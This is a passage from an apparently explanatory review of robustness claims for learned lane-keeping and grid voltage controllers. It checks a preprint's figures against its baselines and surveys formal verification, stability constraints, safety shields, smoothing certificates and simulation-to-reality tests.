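| Safety cost per step | 1 if the car is over 1.5 metres off centre | 1 for each bus outside 0.94–1.06 p.u. |
| Limit on average cost (d) | 10 | 50 |

The lane-keeping limit is generous. In a 3.5-metre lane, the test counts a departure only when a car 1.8 metres wide is 65 centimetres over the line.

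Amiri describes the car model as high-fidelity and derived from CARLA, but gives neither its equations nor the car's speed. Offset, heading error and speed are the variables of the simple kinematic bicycle model. A model with tyre forces would also have to include the car's sideways speed and turning rate. Readers can't judge the attack without knowing the car's speed, because a turn that a car can make at 10 m/s may exceed its tyres' grip at 25 m/s.

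### Could the grid controller act as described?

The voltage task runs on Grid2Op, where an agent normally can't set generator voltages without an option added in version 1.12.2. According to the release notes of Grid2Op (2026), that version also fixed a fault that had prevented users from changing how the simulator sets voltages. It came out a few months before the preprint, so the experiment was possible, but Amiri doesn't name the version or the option. With the option off, every controller would have produced the same voltages, so the differences between controllers suggest that Amiri turned it on or modified the simulator.

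The number of measurements is also unclear. Amiri counts 18, covering the voltages at all buses, the generators' outputs and the demand. The 14-bus grid in Grid2Op's *Available environments* has 14 substations, 6 generators and 11 loads, which would give 31. If the controller received only some of these readings, the selection affects how much of its input the attacker can falsify, because the attacker can change the voltages but not the rest.

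### Where the 35% and the 80% come from

The 35% comes from lane keeping. With a budget of 0.1 radians, RADAR had a worst-case reward of 221.7, compared with 164.2 for RARL, a form of adversarial training without a safety limit. The 80% comes from voltage control, where 28.3% of time steps had a violation under RARL and 5.6% under RADAR.

Amiri calls RARL the strongest baseline, but RSRL, another method in the same preprint, did much better. RSRL limits the safety cost, as RADAR does, and trains against an attacker without memory. In the table below, an improvement means a higher reward or fewer violations, and a dash means the preprint gives no figure.

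| Result under attack | RARL | RSRL | RADAR | RADAR's improvement on RARL | RADAR's improvement on RSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, worst-case reward | 164.2 | 207.8 | 221.7 | 35% | 7% |
| Lane keeping, steps in violation | – | 5.8% | 4.2% | – | 28% |
| Lane keeping, episodes in violation | 58% | 33% | 24% | 59% | 27% |
| Voltage control, steps in violation | 28.3% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 80% | 19% |
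| Voltage control, episodes in violation | – | 42% | 31% | – | 26% |

Against the better baseline, the headline result would be 7% more reward and 19% fewer violations. The 19% is uncertain, because the difference of 1.3 percentage points is only about twice its standard error over five training runs. The preprint mentions four baselines from "the original manuscript" and three later additions, including RSRL, so the headline was probably written before the stronger baseline was added.

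The table also suggests that RADAR's safety limit helped far more than its attacker's memory, although Amiri presents the memory as essential. RARL used the same kind of attacker with a memory but had no safety limit, while RSRL had the limit but not the memory. This comparison is rough because RSRL also defines its safety cost differently. RSRL is hard to find, because the preprint's citation for it leads to a paper on another method.

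Two of the other baselines, SA-MDP and RS-RL, protect a controller against false measurements. In the lane-keeping task, the attacker alters the steering, not the measurements, so the task tests these methods against an attack they were not designed for.

The study has no hand-designed baseline for either task. The proportional steering rule described earlier, with some damping, would settle half a metre from the centre under this attack. On the grid, fixed generator settings would not be affected by false readings. Either baseline might have matched the learned controllers.

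Under attack, 24% of RADAR's drives and 31% of its days on the grid still count as violations. The car nevertheless meets its training limit of 10 steps outside the lane, with an average of 8.4 (4.2% of 200 steps).

### Numbers that contradict each other

Both rewards are the negative of a square, so a total cannot be above zero. Yet Amiri reports positive totals throughout, such as 245.3 for an ordinary lane-keeping controller that is not under attack. A constant added to the reward at each step could explain this, but Amiri does not mention one.

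The 35% has no clear meaning because the reward includes an unknown constant, which sets the score of a perfect drive. If a perfect drive scored 250, the squared offsets in each controller's worst case would total 28.3 for RADAR and 85.8 for RARL, making RADAR's total 67% lower. If a perfect drive scored 300, the same rewards would make RADAR's total 42% lower.

The preprint also defines a violating episode in two ways. One passage counts any episode that breaks a limit at least once, while another counts only episodes whose total safety cost exceeds d. If the 24% follows the first definition, the other 76% of drives never go beyond 1.5 metres, and the violating drives spend an average of 35 steps, or 1.75 seconds, beyond it. If it follows the second, any of the 76% may spend up to half a second beyond that limit.

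Amiri's discussion of the results uses the stricter wording, but that wording fits poorly with the rewards. Each step beyond 1.5 metres subtracts at least 2.25 points, so 35 such steps subtract at least 79. RADAR's worst-case reward is only 21 points below its average without an attack. Both figures can be right only if the car also loses about 58 points without an attack, which would put it typically about half a metre off centre on a straight road.

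Some of the percentages don't match the figures behind them:

- Amiri writes that the attack costs RADAR 12% of its lane-keeping reward. A fall from 242.5 to 221.7 is 9%.
- The preprint puts RADAR's worst-case reward at 1.8 times RARL's at the largest budget. The reported rewards give 1.35 times.
- Another sentence puts RADAR's lead over all baselines at 12% to 35% for every budget tested. That rules out both the 1.8-fold advantage and the 7% lead over RSRL.
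- Training took 22.4 hours according to one column of a table, but two million steps at the listed speed of 89 per second take 6.2 hours. The times for all eight methods roughly fit if the "hours" are really thousands of seconds.

The worst-case reward is the lowest total reward in 100 episodes against one newly trained attacker. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true worst case, although Amiri calls it a lower bound. The average reward against that attacker would be an upper bound.

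Amiri trained a version of RADAR without the attacker's memory to isolate the memory's effect, but the section on that experiment repeats the comparison with RARL instead of giving the result. The discussion later mentions 41% more violations for the version without memory and cites that section, but the figure does not appear there.

Several of these problems could be editing mistakes, so they don't prove that the experiments went wrong. The code might show whether they did. The preprint links to an anonymised repository for reviewers, with a public release promised on acceptance, but another passage still has the placeholder "[URL]" instead of a link. Preprints.org lists the March version as the latest, and the copy of *Robust Adversarial Training* that Amiri posted on SSRN in April has the same abstract.

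### What the study does well

Amiri trained a new attacker from scratch for each evaluation, but with the same design and goal as the attacker used in training. The test therefore favours controllers trained against this design, including RADAR. A different kind of attacker might expose weaknesses that the training and evaluation attackers both missed.

The preprint also reports that, without an attack, RADAR's reward was 1.1% lower than ordinary training's in lane keeping and 2.1% lower in voltage control. These percentages do match the underlying figures. The comparison covers seven baselines, and readers can correct the headline only because Amiri included RSRL and reported its results.

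Finally, Amiri acknowledges that, without a formal guarantee, a vehicle carrying people would still need formal verification or a separate safety mechanism.

### Questions to ask about any robustness claim

1. Which experiment does each headline figure come from, and what are the raw numbers? An 80% reduction can still leave violations in 5.6% of time steps.
2. Did the researchers compare their method with the best baseline in their own tables, and with a simple one such as PID steering, droop control or fixed settings?
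3. What can the attacker change, by how much and in what units? Do the rival methods defend against that kind of attack?
4. How many attackers did the researchers try, and did any differ in design from the one used in training?
5. How strong were the attacks during training? Schott and colleagues point out that weak attacks produce little robustness and strong ones can break learning, so a rival trained at a badly chosen strength will look worse than it is.
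6. Is the "worst case" the lowest average over several attackers or the lowest single episode?
7. What counts as a violation, and how far and for how long did the car or the voltage go past the limit?
8. How well does the controller perform when nobody is attacking?
9. How many controllers did the researchers train, and is the difference between methods larger than the variation between training runs?
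10. Can the stated formula produce the reported rewards, and do the percentages follow from them?
11. Can other researchers obtain the code, the simulator version and the settings needed to repeat the test?

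## Can a proof or a safety filter cover what tests miss?

A proof can rule out failures that tests miss, because it covers every starting point or false reading within stated limits. But it applies to a mathematical model, so its guarantee is lost if the real car or grid behaves differently. A safety filter, which checks each command before the machine carries it out, also depends on a model, as well as on its sensors.

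### Computing every state a car can reach

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, such as every offset between −0.1 and 0.1 metres, and follows the whole set at once. For a neural-network controller, each step runs as follows:

1. Calculate limits on the network's output over the current set, for example a steering angle between 1 and 3 degrees to the right.
2. Apply the model of the car to every combination of state and steering angle within those limits.
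3. Enclose the results in a simple shape, such as a box, and repeat.

If no box touches the lane line, the modelled car cannot leave its lane from any of the starting states during the period covered. If a box touches the line, the car may still stay in its lane, because the boxes are larger than the sets they enclose.

The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a controller halves the car's offset at every step. A crude calculation treats the offset and the correction as unrelated, so it includes cases where a car on the left receives the correction meant for a car on the right. The box from −0.1 to 0.1 metres then grows to ±0.15 after one step and ±5.8 after ten, while the true offset has shrunk to a tenth of a millimetre. Better tools track how the correction depends on the state, and split the starting set into smaller boxes when the result is too loose.

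The same calculation also covers false readings. If an attacker can shift the measured offset by up to ε, the first step uses a box that is wider by ε on each side. The result then holds for every observation attack within that limit.

### A ten-second proof for a simplified car

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 results for neural-network controllers. In one task, which involves steering but not lane keeping, a simplified car has to reach a target within ten seconds. A network with 500 neurons, trained to imitate a model predictive controller, sets the car's acceleration and turning rate every 0.2 seconds. Three tools proved that the car always reaches its target, taking 7.1, 8.0 and 10.5 seconds of computing time.

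The proof covers a small box of starting states, 0.05 units wide in each direction of position, 0.01 radians in heading and 0.01 units in speed. If the units are metres, it would take 68,000 boxes of this size to cover a straight lane for offsets up to 0.85 metres and headings up to 0.1 radians either way, at speeds from 10 to 11 m/s. At eight seconds each, that is about six days. Larger boxes might work in places, but every extra variable, such as tyre slip, multiplies the number again.

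The model also has no tyres or steering delay. Its only disturbance is an error in acceleration of at most 0.0001, and the controller's measurements are always correct, so the proof does not cover observation attacks.

Training affects how hard a controller is to verify. In another of the competition's tasks, a robot has to drive round an obstacle and reach a goal in six seconds. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with a form of adversarial training that used whole sets of possible states instead of single states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second.

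A small change to the model can determine whether a controller passes verification. Three tools proved that a controller acting every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into a permitted range within half a second. The fourth tool, immrax, models the same controller as acting continuously and found a starting state from which it fails.

Network size is another limit. Sasaki and colleagues note that no network in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs, far fewer inputs than a camera image has pixels.

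Two studies deal with lane keeping itself. *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification* (2023) gives an outer bound on the states a lane-keeping controller can reach on roads whose curves were not in its training data. The bound is meant for safety checks during driving. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) looks for all states from which some series of steering commands could keep a 2-metre-wide car travelling at 6 m/s in a 3.5-metre lane indefinitely.

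The second study replaces the bicycle model with a neural network that imitates it, using hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons. The network's mean squared error corresponds to about 0.7 millimetres per step if the units are metres, but this is an average, and a guarantee about the bicycle model would need a limit on the largest error. The resulting set describes where a car could stay in its lane, but it doesn't show that a particular trained controller would keep it there.

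### When the controller uses a camera

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes a typical vision-based lane-keeping system. A network called LaneNet finds the lane lines in a 512 by 256 pixel image, a curve-fitting step turns them into an offset and a heading error, and a short formula computes the steering angle. The formula and the car model are easy to analyse, but no equation gives the image a camera would record from each position on the road.

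Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, trained a second network to generate the camera image from the physical state, giving most weight to the pixels that affect the controller's action. They ran the reachability analysis with the generated images in place of the camera. They tested the method on a braking car in CARLA and three standard control exercises, but not on lane keeping. In one exercise, balancing a pole on a cart, a better way of splitting the set of starting states cut the share left undecided from 21.9% to 8.2%.

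This proof applies to the controller and the drawn images together. If a real camera records glare or a tar seam that the second network never draws, the controller may react in a way that the proof does not cover.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) takes a more limited approach to networks that turn camera images directly into steering. At every eighth control step around a lap, the method blends a visual disturbance into the clear image at every strength from none to full. The CROWN algorithm then calculates an interval containing every steering angle the network could produce for these images. The study compares the lasting steering error with the error that would use up the car's spare room in the lane within a set time.

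If a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase must stay within a 0.85-metre margin for one second, the permitted steering error is about 2.6 degrees at 10 m/s and 0.4 degrees at 25 m/s. The result covers only the positions checked and the chosen disturbance, and does not follow the car from one position to the next. *Testing Between the Test Cases* describes such evidence as one part of a safety case and not a substitute for the whole.

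### Voltage controllers that are stable by design

For voltage control, researchers can restrict the network before training so that every controller it can learn is stable, meaning that voltage errors die out over time. Take one bus whose voltage rises by X for each unit of reactive power. At every step, the inverter changes its reactive power by −k(V − 1), where k sets the strength of the response. The next voltage error is then

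V_next − 1 = (1 − kX)(V − 1)

The error shrinks if 1 − kX lies between −1 and 1, which means 0 < kX < 2. With X = 0.04, as in the two-bus network, and a starting error of 0.02 p.u., the results are:

| k | kX | Error after one step | Error after two steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.007 | Shrinks steadily |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Corrected at once |
| 45 | 1.8 | −0.016 | 0.013 | Overshoots but shrinks |
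| 60 | 2.4 | −0.028 | 0.039 | Grows |

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles, such as (V − 1)² in the first three rows. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* constructs one for a distribution grid and uses it to prove that the learned controller is stable. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) pursues the same idea for decentralised control, in which each inverter responds to the voltage at its own bus.

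Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, give a general condition for many buses:

0 ≺ diag(k) ≺ 2X⁻¹

Here X is a matrix that describes how reactive power at each bus affects the voltage at every bus, and diag(k) is the diagonal matrix of the controllers' largest permitted slopes. A ≺ B means that B − A is positive definite, the matrix equivalent of a positive number. For one bus, the condition reduces to 0 < kX < 2.

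The matrix form matters because controllers affect each other. Cui and colleagues use a small example in which X has 0.20 and 0.97 on the diagonal and −0.16 elsewhere. A slope of 9 at the first bus would be stable by itself, since 9 × 0.20 = 1.8 is below 2, and so would a slope of 2 at the second. Together, the two slopes violate the condition, and errors can grow by about 55% per step.

To meet the condition, Cui and colleagues build each controller from straight segments. Its output has the same sign as the voltage error and rises with it, and no segment may be steeper than the limit for that bus. Training can choose any shape within these rules. In their test on a 33-bus grid, an unconstrained neural network trained by reinforcement learning made the voltages oscillate widely, while the constrained one was stable. The constrained network also averaged 0.36 on a combined measure of voltage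 error and control effort, where lower is better, against 0.44 for the best straight-line controller.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, extend the approach to inverters that share measurements. Their condition applies to all the controllers taken together, so a single controller has more freedom. Each inverter moves only a share η of the way to its new setting at each step, and the system is stable if

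η < min{ 1, 2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²) }

where L is the steepest response and ‖X‖ the size of X. This condition would cure the swinging voltage in the earlier droop example. With X = 0.04 and a slope of 30, the limit on η is 0.82, so the swings die out if the inverter moves, say, half of the way each time.

### Stable voltages can still be unsafe

A stable voltage can settle outside its limits. In full sun, the inverter in the two-bus network can lower the voltage by only about 0.027 p.u. If solar power has raised the voltage to 1.08 p.u., the inverter brings it down to 1.053 p.u. and holds it there, still above the limit.

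The guarantee also depends on X, which Cui and colleagues assume the operator knows, for example from smart-meter data. If the operator reroutes power along a longer line and X doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, kX for a controller with k = 30 rises from 1.2 to 2.4, and the controller becomes unstable. Both proofs use a linear approximation of the grid. Yuan and colleagues note that on the real, nonlinear grid the guarantee holds only near the settled state, but they do not establish how near. They also assume that demand and solar output stay constant while the voltage settles.

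False sensor readings are a separate problem. If the sensor reads 0.05 p.u. too low, the controller steers the reading to 1 and the true voltage to 1.05, provided the inverter has enough capacity. If the error changes sign at every step and kX = 1.8, an error of size b builds up to a voltage swing of 9b either way. At night, when the inverter can use its whole rating for reactive power, an error of 0.005 p.u., which is smaller than that of a typical utility meter, could make the voltage swing by 0.045 either way. With kX at or below 1, the swing can't exceed b, but a test that checks only stability would pass either controller.

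### Filters that replace unsafe commands

A runtime filter, or shield, leaves the learned controller as it is. It predicts the result of each command, lets safe commands through and replaces the others. A control barrier function is a way to define "safe" for such a filter. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive only where the system is safe, and the filter accepts a command only if

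h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(present state)

where α is between 0 and 1. The safety margin h can then shrink by at most the share α in one step, so it never becomes negative. With α = 1, the filter only checks that the next state is safe.

For lane keeping, a check of the next position comes too late. A car at 10 m/s that points 0.1 radians towards the line drifts sideways at 1 m/s. Steering changes its heading first, so no command can stop the drift within one step. If the tyres allow a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s², the car needs 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to stop drifting. A usable margin is therefore

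h = 0.85 − y − w² / (2a)

for a car with 0.85 metres to spare, an offset y towards the line, a sideways speed w and an available acceleration a. The filter has to step in by an offset of 0.60 metres.

If snow halves the available acceleration, the car needs 0.5 metres and this filter steps in 0.25 metres too late. If a false reading puts the car 0.3 metres closer to the centre than it is, the filter steps in 0.3 metres too late. An observation attack can therefore make both the controller and the filter act wrongly, unless the filter has its own sensors.

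Inverter settings are easier to check because they have no lasting effect in a power-flow simulator, so the filter only needs to predict one step ahead. But it still needs accurate measurements. In the two-bus example, a filter that relied on the faulty sensor would allow the inverter to stay idle.

### A shield for overloaded power lines

In 2026, Malik used Grid2Op to test a shield that protects lines from overload but does not control voltage. At each step, the learned controller either does nothing or disconnects one line. The shield simulates the action one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its rating, although elsewhere the paper describes replacing it with the nearest safe action. In the hierarchical version, a high-level controller proposes goals for the network's layout and a lower layer carries them out.

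Malik trained the controllers on a 14-bus grid, then tested them there with a line out of service and on a larger grid without retraining. Each run had at most 200 steps, and a line loading of 1 is the limit:

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions replaced per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line outage | Ordinary | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line outage | Ordinary with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
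| Small grid, line outage | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Ordinary | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage, the shield tripled the ordinary controller's survival time, but the average peak loading was still 14% above the limit, probably because doing nothing is unsafe when the remaining lines are already overloaded. A shield guarantees safety only if a safe replacement action always exists.

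The hierarchical controller did far better, but its shield replaced only one action in every four runs, so most of the gain probably came from the hierarchy. The outage test can't confirm this because it didn't include a hierarchical controller without a shield. On the large grid, the ordinary controller without any protection did almost as well as the full system.

The shield also had an unusually good model because it made predictions with the same simulator that ran the test. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for that simulator. None of the tests included false measurements.

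### Certificates that limit a controller's reaction

A controller that reacts only slightly to small changes in its measurements is harder to mislead. Liu and colleagues turned this into an upper limit on the average safety cost under any observation attack within the budget ε:

d + 2LεC · ( 1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)² ) · ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

Here d is the cost limit without an attack, C is the highest cost of one step, and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state in one step. L limits how much the controller's action probabilities can change for a given change in the measurements.

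With C = 1 and a typical discount factor γ of 0.99, the formula gives a useful limit on cost only when Lε is below about 0.0025. At Lε = 0.05, the limit is more than 20,000, but the discounted cost of an episode can never exceed 100, even if every step is unsafe.

Randomised smoothing is a way to make a controller react less sharply. The software adds random noise to the measurements many times and averages the network's outputs. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the outputs span a range W, a false reading of size ε can change the average by at most

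W · ( 2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For steering between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, a false offset of 5 centimetres and noise of 10 centimetres, the limit is 0.20 radians. That is a valid certificate for the steering command, but an uncorrected error of half that size took the car in the 10 m/s example 1.5 metres off course in 0.9 seconds. Noise of 50 centimetres lowers the limit to 0.04 radians, but it also blurs the difference between a car in the centre of its lane and one near the line.

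Smoothing can also give a lower limit on the average reward under attack, but that does not limit lane departures. A certificate for lane departure has to cover the whole drive. Suppose the car stays in its lane in a share p of runs with noise added at every step but no attack. If B is the square root of the sum of all the attacker's squared changes during a run, the share under attack is at least

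Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Over 200 steps, an attacker who can shift each reading by up to ε can reach B = 14ε. With p at 99% and noise of 10 centimetres, the certificate guarantees that the car stays in its lane in 82% of runs if ε is 1 centimetre, and in almost none if ε is 5 centimetres. The true share may be much higher. The value of p comes from simulated runs, so the 82% guarantee holds only for a car that behaves like the simulated one.

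## Does a simulated lane-keeping result hold for a real car?

A simulated lane-keeping result holds only partly for a real car. In one set of matched tests, a lane-keeping network handled 86 difficult conditions in a simulator, but its counterpart on a small robot car left the track in 25 of them. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call this error false confidence in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. The opposite error, a false alarm, is a failure in simulation that does not occur on the real vehicle.

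Only 34 of the 235 reviewed studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions. There is even less evidence from physical tests of lane keeping, and most of it comes from robot cars small enough to drive indoors. The studies with the best numbers used networks trained by imitating a human driver rather than by reinforcement learning.

### Images, tyres, delays and missing situations

A simulated drive can differ from a real one for four main reasons.

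Simulated camera images differ from real ones. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with engineers at several companies, who said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation. They also said that a simulator good enough for testing control may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

A real car's tyres and road surface also differ from the simulated ones. A car can take a bend of radius r at no more than √(μ·g·r), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. For a radius of 100 metres, the limit is about 80 km/h when μ is 0.5, 62 km/h at 0.3 and 36 km/h at 0.1, a typical value for ice. A controller trained at one value of μ may enter a real bend too fast if the road's μ is lower.

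In a real car, the camera, the computer and the steering motor each add delay. A controller trained without these delays may correct the same error twice, because its first correction has not yet changed the measurements.

Finally, the real car may meet something that nobody put into the simulator, such as roadworks with two sets of lane lines. More accurate physics does not help with this.

### Lane keeping in snow

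Aghdasian and colleagues tried to prepare controllers for several of these differences at once by training them in the CARLA driving simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.6, artificial snowflakes on the camera images and randomly deleted lane lines.

They compared four controllers. DDPG is an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other three trained with an attacker that supplied a tenth of every command:

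executed command = 0.9 · controller's command + 0.1 · attacker's command

AR-DDPG adds only this attacker. AR-RDPG also has a memory of earlier measurements. AR-CADPG has no memory, but it processes the camera image itself and learns which parts to focus on. The other three controllers rely on a separate network that estimates the lane's centre line. AR-RDPG and AR-CADPG also receive the car's offset and heading error as numbers, so neither has to steer by the image alone.

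For the test, Aghdasian and colleagues lowered the friction coefficient to 0.5 and ran the controllers on 50 random routes, through the same four simulated towns as in training:

| Controller | Root mean square error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.42 m | 0.22 m |
| AR-DDPG | 0.34 m | 0.17 m |
| AR-RDPG | 0.27 m | 0.14 m |
| AR-CADPG | 0.23 m | 0.11 m |

The error fell by 19 centimetres from the first controller to the last. Adding the attacker accounts for 8 of those centimetres, and the other 11 came with changes to the network.

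Aghdasian and colleagues present the error as the distance from the lane centre, but their formula subtracts the true lateral position from a "predicted" one. Taken literally, the formula measures how accurately the software locates the car, so it is not entirely clear which of the two they report. The two columns also imply that much of the error is constant. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the square of the standard deviation, so the average error is roughly 0.36 metres for DDPG and 0.20 metres for AR-CADPG. If these are distances from the centre, both cars tended to drive to one side of the lane.

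A run ended when the car crashed or changed lane, but the study does not report how many runs ended that way. The attacker took part only in training, so the figure of 0.23 metres describes accuracy in simulated snow, not the worst case under an optimised attack. The snow was also fairly mild. Aghdasian and colleagues compare a coefficient of 0.5 to icy or compacted snow, but real ice is usually far more slippery.

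They then moved AR-RDPG and AR-CADPG to a JetRacer, a small robot car with a camera. They built a track from tatami mats and added reflective surfaces, gaps in the lane lines, artificial snow and patches of oil. Before the test, they fine-tuned both controllers on a limited set of real drives. They report that AR-CADPG followed the lane more steadily and recovered better from disturbances, but they give no tracking error, number of runs or count of departures. They also give no results from before the fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much of the performance came from training in simulation.

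Gao and colleagues, whose constrained controllers missed some of their limits in simulation, also drove a real Duckietown robot. It completed a small loop, a zig-zag course and a loop with obstacles, and they describe no retraining on real data. They write that the robot "navigates smoothly", but again give numbers only for the simulated runs.

### The same tests on a simulated and a real robot car

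In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared driving in simulation with driving a physical car. They used a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale robot car, and built a simulated copy of the car and its 11-metre track. They trained three network designs to imitate a human driver, with one version of each for the simulator and another for the real car. All six could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

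In undisturbed driving, the networks' steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and on the real car. But the cars' positions on the track differed, and the real car made sharper and more frequent corrections. A test that compared only steering commands would have missed these differences.

Stocco and colleagues then altered the camera images during 642 one-lap runs, half in the simulator and half on the real car. Most runs used ordinary image faults, such as blur or fog, at five levels of severity. The others used an attack that adds one precomputed pattern to every image and pushes the steering in a chosen direction. The table gives the combined results for the three designs, with the number of runs in which the car left the track and did not return in brackets.

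| Change to the image | Runs in each setting | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 (39) | 43 (41) |
| Blur | 75 | 54 (36) | 62 (57) |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 (50) | 53 (49) |
| Brightness, contrast, colour | 45 | 27 (21) | 38 (36) |
| Lower resolution or distortion | 45 | 15 (6) | 10 (8) |
| All ordinary faults | 285 | 197 (152) | 206 (191) |
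| Attack pattern | 36 | 32 (28) | 22 (22) |

With ordinary faults, the simulated and real cars had nearly the same total number of failures, but the real car recovered far less often. Simulated and real results matched least well under changes in brightness, contrast and colour, where the simulated car stayed on the track throughout 18 of 45 runs and the real car throughout only 7. Noise and weather effects gave similar totals in both settings. In 58% of all pairs, the simulated and real runs had the same severity score, which combines the kind of failure with how far the car had got. The real run was worse in 27% and the simulated run in 15%.

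The attack pattern was less harmful to the real car than to the simulated one. One design, Chauffeur, failed 8 of 12 attacked runs in simulation and none on the track, while another, DAVE-2, failed all 12 in both. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier and less predictable, which weakens a precomputed pattern. They conclude that developers can test such attacks in simulation alone, because no attack was worse on the real car. But the simulated car passed only four of the attacked runs, so only those four could have shown a failure on the track that did not occur in simulation.

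The result may not extend to stronger attacks either. Fan, Jiang and colleagues forced a different robot car off its track in nearly every run by calculating new false readings at every step. Stocco and colleagues also trained separate networks for the two settings, so some of the differences may come from the training data rather than the simulator.

The paper also describes a way to predict which simulated successes hide failures on the real car, so that not every test has to be repeated there. The method estimates a network's uncertainty by measuring how much its steering output varies when the software randomly switches off parts of the network. Only successful simulated runs with above-median uncertainty are then repeated on the car. This would have skipped 44 of 86 physical tests and still found 21 of the 25 hidden failures. The paper reports the 4 missed failures as 5% of all 86 tests,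 but they are 16% of the hidden failures.

### Replacing the simulation one part at a time

Comparing simulation with reality does not show which part of the simulation was wrong. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) also tested a Donkey Car in two setups between simulation and reality. In the first, the real car drives but its software receives simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the car uses its real sensors and the researchers insert virtual obstacles into the data.

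The car had to keep its lane and avoid two obstacles. One driving system was a network that steers from camera images, trained on real drives. The other detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path and follows it by pure pursuit. Both passed every run on an easy course. The share of failed runs on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room was:

| Course | System | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
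|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder | Depth sensor and planner | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | Camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| New room | Depth sensor and planner | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

The simulator overestimated the camera network's failures on the harder course and underestimated them in the new room. A single correction factor could not fix both errors, because they are in opposite directions. The network's results on the harder course were the same when it drove the real car using simulated images, so the overestimate came from the images and not from the simulated steering or tyres. The simulated images differed from the real ones this network was trained on, whereas a network trained in simulation has this problem with real images.

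When the planner was given the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs on the real car. Its earlier failures therefore came from the depth sensor, which had worked better in simulation than it did on the car.

The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. Its turning radius averaged 0.98 metres in either direction, compared with 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left for the real car. The planner handled this difference, probably because it kept measuring the car's position and correcting its course. With a fixed series of steering commands, the real car would have ended up in the wrong place.

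The samples are small: if the true failure rates were equal, a gap as large as four failures in eight runs against none in eight would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Mixed reality also had an easier task than the simulator, because only the obstacles had to be simulated. At 0.6 m/s, a turn with a radius of 1.14 metres requires a lateral acceleration of only 0.3 m/s², far below what ordinary tyres can sustain. Images mattered more than vehicle motion in this experiment, but it could not show what happens when a full-size car starts to slide.

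### When simulators disagree

Researchers without a real car can at least check whether a second simulator produces the same result. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) did this with a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, not a lane-keeping system. The study ran the system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, using nearly identical scenes with one straight road, one car and one pedestrian. In each simulator, a search algorithm varied the speeds and the pedestrian's path to produce 400 dangerous situations. A situation counted as unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system failed to detect them.

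PreScan produced 229 unsafe situations, of which only 78 (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the others, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and in the remaining 45 the system detected the pedestrian. Of the 236 unsafe situations produced in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. The only simple rule that held in both simulators was that every situation the search found above 72 km/h was unsafe.

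Robustness benchmarks that use optimised attacks search for the worst failure in a simulator, even if that failure depends on a peculiarity of the simulator. The strongest attack in one simulator may therefore be weak elsewhere, though the 90% figure shows that this does not always happen.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) deals with disagreement between simulators by running a lane-keeping network in two general-purpose simulators and giving priority to the failures on which they agree. Together, the two were better than either alone at predicting failures in a third simulator, modelled on a small robot car. This does not show that they would predict failures of the physical car.

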